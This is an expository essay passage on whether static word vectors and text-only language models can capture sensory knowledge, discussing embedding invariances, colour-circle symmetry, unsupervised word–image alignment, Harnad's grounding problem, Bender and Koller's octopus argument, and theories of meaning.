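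A 2026 study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, includes another such test. Barenholtz found that averaged static vectors could identify which of 12 emotions a character feels in stories that avoid naming it, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. But Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same, so the average of the word vectors barely changes. Similar scenarios would test the ordering claim for the senses. For example, descriptions of a tap dripping one metre from a bed and twenty metres from it share nearly all their words, but the nearer tap is more likely to keep someone awake.

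## What relations among words cannot settle

More text or a better model might raise scores on tests of sensory knowledge, but even perfect scores would leave some questions open. The answers depend largely on what "sensory content" means. It can mean relations among percepts, such as orange looking more like red than like blue; the ability to recognise a stimulus, such as picking out the orange cup on a shelf; or what it is like to see orange.

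Three of the four claims about word vectors are about relations, and the fourth is about recognition. None is about what an experience is like. An argument about one of these kinds of content may not apply to the others.

### Different vectors for the same text

Word2Vec and GloVe training depends only on dot products, which rotating the whole space does not change. Each run therefore produces a space with a random orientation, as *Word Embeddings* (2020) points out. Researchers can compare runs only through quantities that rotation does not change, such as cosine similarity.

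Rotation is only one of the changes that training cannot detect. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that stretching the space can also leave the fit unchanged. For any invertible matrix $C$, a word vector $v_w$ and a neighbour vector $v'_c$,

$$\left(C^{-\top}v'_c\right)\cdot\left(C\,v_w\right)=v'_c\cdot v_w$$

where $C^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $C$ with its rows and columns swapped. Whatever $C$ does to the word vectors, a matching change to the neighbour vectors cancels it.

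Suppose *thunder* has the word vector (1, 2), *whisper* has the word vector (2, −1), and *deafening* has the neighbour vector (1, 1). The dot products with *deafening* are 3 for *thunder* and 1 for *whisper*, and the cosine between *thunder* and *whisper* is 0. If we triple the first number of every word vector and divide the first number of every neighbour vector by three, *thunder* becomes (3, 2), *whisper* (6, −1) and *deafening* (1/3, 1). The dot products are still 3 and 1, so the new vectors fit the text exactly as well, but the cosine between *thunder* and *whisper* is now 0.73.

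By Carrington and colleagues' formula, vectors with 300 numbers can change in 90,000 independent ways without affecting how well they fit the training data, and 45,149 of these change the cosines between vectors. They conclude that one set of vectors may score higher than another on word tests largely because of an arbitrary choice among solutions that fit equally well. This could explain some of the gap between GloVe and Word2Vec in Grand and colleagues' projections.

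In practice the problem is smaller than those figures suggest. Training usually starts both sets of vectors near zero and adjusts them together, which tends to keep them in balance and rules out extreme stretching. Stretching also affects linear probes less than cosines, because a probe can adjust its weights to compensate. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) compares sets of vectors without cosines, using the co-occurrence probabilities they predict, which no invertible transformation can change.

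### A perfectly even circle of colours

Even when we know the similarities among words for certain, there may be more than one way to match the words to the things they name. Suppose the vectors for *red*, *yellow*, *green*, *cyan*, *blue* and *magenta* form an evenly spaced circle, in that order. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.5, words two steps apart −0.5, and opposites −1. Someone who does not know these words has six paint samples, one in each hue, and sees that their similarities follow the same pattern. That person could match the words to the samples in several ways that all preserve the similarities.

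There are 720 ways to pair the words with the samples, and 12 of them reproduce every similarity exactly. Six come from turning the circle by some number of steps, and the other six from flipping it over and then turning it. Only one of the 12 is right, and the similarities alone are not enough to identify it. The circle of fifths in Bach's chords has the same ambiguity, and Karkada and colleagues name the colour wheel as another scale that repeats.

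Uneven spacing leaves fewer possible pairings. If *red* and *yellow* are 40 degrees apart, every other gap is 64 degrees, and the samples show the same pattern, two pairings remain. One is the right pairing, and the other is its mirror image, which swaps *red* with *yellow*, *green* with *magenta*, and *cyan* with *blue*. If *red* and *yellow* stay 40 degrees apart but the gap between *yellow* and *green* is 80 degrees and the remaining four are 60, only the right pairing fits.

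Links to other words can also help. In the even circle, *hot* might be closest to *red* and less similar to each other colour the further it is from *red*. A person who knows what *hot* means and associates the red sample with heat could then discard all but two pairings. One is right, and the other keeps *red* and *cyan* in place but swaps *yellow* with *magenta* and *green* with *blue*. A link between *yellow* and *ripe* would exclude the wrong one.

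But *hot* is also just a word. If this person did not already know what *hot* meant, they could turn the colour circle halfway round, swap *hot* with *cold*, and find that every relation still held. In a real vocabulary the swap would not fit perfectly, because *hot* goes with *dog* and *topic*, and *cold* with *war* and *case*. However, an irregularity helps someone find the right match only if it appears both in the words and in what people perceive, and these have no counterpart in how heat feels.

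### Matching words and pictures without labels

Roads and Love tested whether real words and pictures share enough irregularities to identify which word matches which picture (*Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, 2019). For the words, they used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. For the pictures, they ran the GloVe algorithm on the labels of about 9 million photographs, treating two labels as neighbours if they belonged to the same photograph. They did the same for sound, using the labels of about 2 million ten-second YouTube clips.

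Each set of vectors gives a table of similarities, for instance between *dog* and *cat*. Roads and Love took many possible pairings of the words with the items in another set, and scored each pairing by the Spearman correlation between the two tables. The score uses no information about which word goes with which picture. To find out whether better pairings score higher, they sampled up to 10,000 pairings for each possible number of correct matches:

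| Number of concepts | Correlation between a pairing's score and its accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

The problem gets easier as the vocabulary grows, because each concept has more relations that distinguish it. For words and sounds, the correlation was 0.92. Roads and Love also describe the extreme case where every concept is equally similar to every other, so no pairing is better than another.

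Even when the correlation is high, the best-scoring pairing may be wrong. With 59 concepts there are more than 10⁷⁹ possible pairings. Roads and Love measured how the right pairing scores against wrong ones, on a scale from 0, where every wrong pairing scores higher, to 1, where none does. The result was 0.945 for words and pictures, and adding sounds raised it only to 0.954. Even a small share of 10⁷⁹ is a vast number of wrong pairings with better scores, although the sampling gave extra weight to pairings that were nearly right. Roads and Love leave open how a learner could search through so many.

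The method is also least sensitive to the details that matter most for sensory knowledge. Swapping two things of the same kind, such as *pear* and *apple*, lowered the score by 0.16 per cent on average, compared with 1.31 per cent for things of different kinds, such as *pear* and *violin*.

The picture and sound vectors came from labels, many of them written by people who already shared the categories that words name. Roads and Love repeated the test with features from a network that learned from pixels without labels, and still found fairly good alignment. But they took one photograph for each category from a collection that people had already sorted, so people had still supplied the categories.

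The results also bear on recognition, because a system that found the right pairing of words with images could name a pear in a photograph without having been given a labelled example. It would need photographs as well as word vectors. Kiela and Clark's program almost never named a sound correctly, even with labelled examples for the other words.

### The dictionary with no way out

The best-known argument that symbols need more than other symbols comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads to more characters that the reader does not understand. Somebody who already speaks another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because they know what the world is like and what its people were likely to write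 about. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for somebody learning a first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature to read. Applied to a program trained on text, the argument is:

1. The program has only symbols, whose shapes are arbitrary, and the relations among them.
2. Relations among symbols lead only to other symbols.
3. A symbol has a meaning of its own, as opposed to one that a reader supplies, only if it connects, directly or through other symbols, to something that is not a symbol.
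4. Therefore, none of the program's symbols has a meaning of its own.

It is not obvious whether this applies to word vectors. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad criticized only symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, whereas the philosopher John Searle's related Chinese Room argument also covered neural networks. Harnad did exempt networks that are not symbol systems, but he had in mind networks that learn to connect names to sensory patterns. Word2Vec receives only words, so the exemption does little to free it from the problem.

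Harnad proposed a solution. People can *discriminate*, or judge how alike two things in front of them are, and *identify*, or name a thing. He suggested that discrimination uses copies of what reaches the senses, while identification uses features that reliably separate, for instance, horses from everything else. Once a basic set of names is linked to the senses in this way, people can learn other names from descriptions. A person who can identify horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "horse with stripes".

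This makes Harnad's view compatible with much of what his opponents say. In 1997 the psychologists Landauer and Dumais presented latent semantic analysis (LSA), an ancestor of Word2Vec that compresses a table of which words occur in which encyclopedia passages. In their simulation of a schoolchild's reading, each new paragraph added about 0.05 words to the child's vocabulary through the words it contained, and about 0.15 through its effect on the vectors of other words. Three quarters of the learning therefore came from text that did not contain the word being learned.

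Landauer and Dumais accept that words must sometimes be connected to the world, but they deny that most words need a direct connection. If a child's knowledge of language already places *rabbit* close to *animal*, *furry*, *fast* and *ears*, a few encounters with a rabbit are enough to connect the word to the right thing. They suggested adding pictures to LSA's table as extra columns, which is roughly what Bruni, De Deyne and others later did with joint vectors.

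Their evidence comes from multiple-choice vocabulary tests, which measure relations among words, so it does not show that any word in LSA has a meaning of its own. They concede that the only reference LSA learned was to other words. In *Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a disembodied learning machine, acquires human word meaning*, Landauer (1999) goes further and offers LSA as a counterexample to the claim that human-like knowledge requires a human body. He thus rejects Harnad's requirement that symbols be linked to something other than symbols, at least for much of what people know. LSA's success supports his position if knowledge consists of relations among words, but not if it includes the ability to tell a rabbit from a hare.

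### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story to argue against the idea that meaning can be learned from text alone. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them replies. It has never seen the islands or anything the messages describe. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering in that person's place.

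Small talk goes well. Then the other islander, attacked by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. The argument behind the story is:

1. The meaning of an expression is the link between its form (the sounds or marks) and what a speaker uses it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. A learner trained only on text receives only form.
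3. Nobody can work out the link from form alone.
4. Therefore, a learner trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

The octopus is a more capable learner than any word-vector model, and the argument covers all learning from text alone, however powerful the learner. The disputed step is the claim that nobody can work out the link between form and meaning from form alone. If working out the link means pointing to a bear, the claim is plausible, because the octopus has no way to see one. If it means giving good advice about bears, the claim has not held up, because current language models answer such questions sensibly. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) say in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that people can no longer reliably tell the best models' writing from human writing.

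The story makes failure especially likely, because the octopus hears only two people, who may never have mentioned a bear. Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, some of whom have encountered bears. Their success shows that text contains a great deal of information about what bears do and what people can do with sticks, but that information does not enable them to recognise the sound of a growl.

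### Text by people who can see

Several psychologists reply that text carries more than form because the people who write it perceive the world. Max Louwerse, who studied words such as *sour* and *blaring* with Louise Connell, argues that language therefore encodes many perceptual relations, so people can often rely on links among words instead of imagining the thing described. He also holds that some words connect directly to perception, as Harnad requires, but he rejects the assumption that relations among words carry no information about percepts.

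Van Paridon and Lupyan apply the idea to colour. A person who cannot see colours can align their use of *red* and *blue* with other people's by using the traces that sight leaves in language, even if they never speak to each other. This explains how a community can agree on such words when some members cannot see the colours. The agreement is about associations, and does not imply that blind people could pick out a red cup by sight.

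Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten argue that a sufficiently powerful program must, in learning to predict text, also learn the structure that produced the text, including how people perceive things. They add that a vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that earlier speakers worked out, which are much easier to learn than to invent. They therefore reject Bender and Koller's claim that form is not enough to learn meaning, at least for relations among percepts.

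The evidence for it is stronger for pitch and colour than for the timbres of instruments. The argument also depends on powerful learners that use whole passages. Word2Vec predicts a word's neighbours but ignores their order, so a similar argument supports only the claim that it learns the parts of the structure that affect which words occur together.

### Meaning as a role

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected a different step, the claim that meaning is mainly a link to things outside language. They think meaning comes mostly from a concept's role, that is, its relations to other concepts, and that a language model may have some of those relations. People understand words for things that don't exist, and correctly use many words for things they have never encountered. Landauer and Dumais give the similar example of well-read adults who know that Buddha sat under a banyan tree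 but have no idea what a banyan is.

Roads and Love trace a related idea to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. If somebody says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the word might mean the rabbit, its ears or the colour of its fur. Pointing does not settle which, so a link to the world is not enough to fix meaning either. Quine suggested that the meaning may come from the word's place in a whole system of concepts.

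On this view, Harnad's and Bender and Koller's conclusions do not follow, because both define meaning in a way that text-only learners cannot satisfy. Whether that definition is right matters little for words like *justice* or *Tuesday*, where relations to other words may be nearly all there is to know. But sighted people apply *red* when they see something red, and this is part of the word's role for them. A text-only learner lacks that part, and in the even circle of colours, the remaining relations would not distinguish red from green.

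Defenders can answer that no real colour word has such a symmetrical role, which is probably true across a person's whole vocabulary. But that answer depends on how irregular the relations among words are, and static vectors capture some of those relations only loosely, as the poor match between colour words and the colour map in Abdou and colleagues' tests shows. Even if no other word could fill the role of "red", a program without a camera still couldn't find the red cup.

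### Limits that apply only to static vectors

Some objections to word vectors, such as that they mix a word's different uses, are not objections to learning from text. In Landauer and Dumais's LSA, the vector for *fly* had a cosine of 0.69 with *insect* and 0.53 with *airplane*, but only 0.02 with *ball*. When they averaged the vectors of the words in a sentence about a baseball player catching a high fly, the result was closer to *ball* (0.37) than to *insect* (0.17), because the surrounding words supplied the right topic. Language models routinely make this kind of adjustment for context.

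Similarity also poorly captures a concept's role in inference. Anything scarlet is red, but many red things are not scarlet. Cosine similarity and PMI are symmetric, so neither represents this difference. A probe trained on labelled examples might recover it, but the vectors contain no procedure for inferring that a scarlet thing is red.

Static vectors also cannot combine words as Harnad's account requires. Adding the vectors for *horse* and *stripes* gives the same result whether the horse has the stripes or is standing beside them, so someone using the sum to look for a zebra could not tell which was meant. A language model trained on text can use the grammar of the description, so this limit does not apply to all learning from text.

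Recognition is a problem for both static word vectors and text-only language models. A language model can name a colour from its hex code, as in Marjieh and colleagues' tests, but something had to measure the colour and write the code down. Static models have no vector for a code that was missing from their training text, and neither kind of model can recognise a cup on a shelf without a sensor.

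### What an ache is like

Giving a system eyes and ears would not settle whether it has experiences. Harnad proposed a test in which a system must discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He says passing it would not guarantee that the system had captured subjective meaning, though he thinks it is as close as anyone can hope to get. A system's success at recognising orange cups is therefore evidence of its abilities, but not direct evidence that seeing them is like anything for it.

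The even circle of colours raises the same difficulty between two people. One person might experience red the way the other experiences green, with all their other colour experiences shifted by the same amount around the circle. Both would still call tomatoes red and judge the same colours similar. Human colour perception is uneven, so an exact swap may be impossible. That unevenness limits which experiences could fit the relations, but the relations alone do not show that any experience is present.

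Landauer and Dumais consider how people come to share words for private experiences, such as *ache*. In their example, a mother says "nache" whenever she has a dull pain in her knee. The child later thinks "nache" when its own knee hurts, although nobody used the word on those occasions. The situations and surrounding words led the child to the right feeling, but language only helped to name a pain the child already had. A program that had the same word vectors but felt no pain would have the relations between *ache* and other words, with no feeling to attach the name to.
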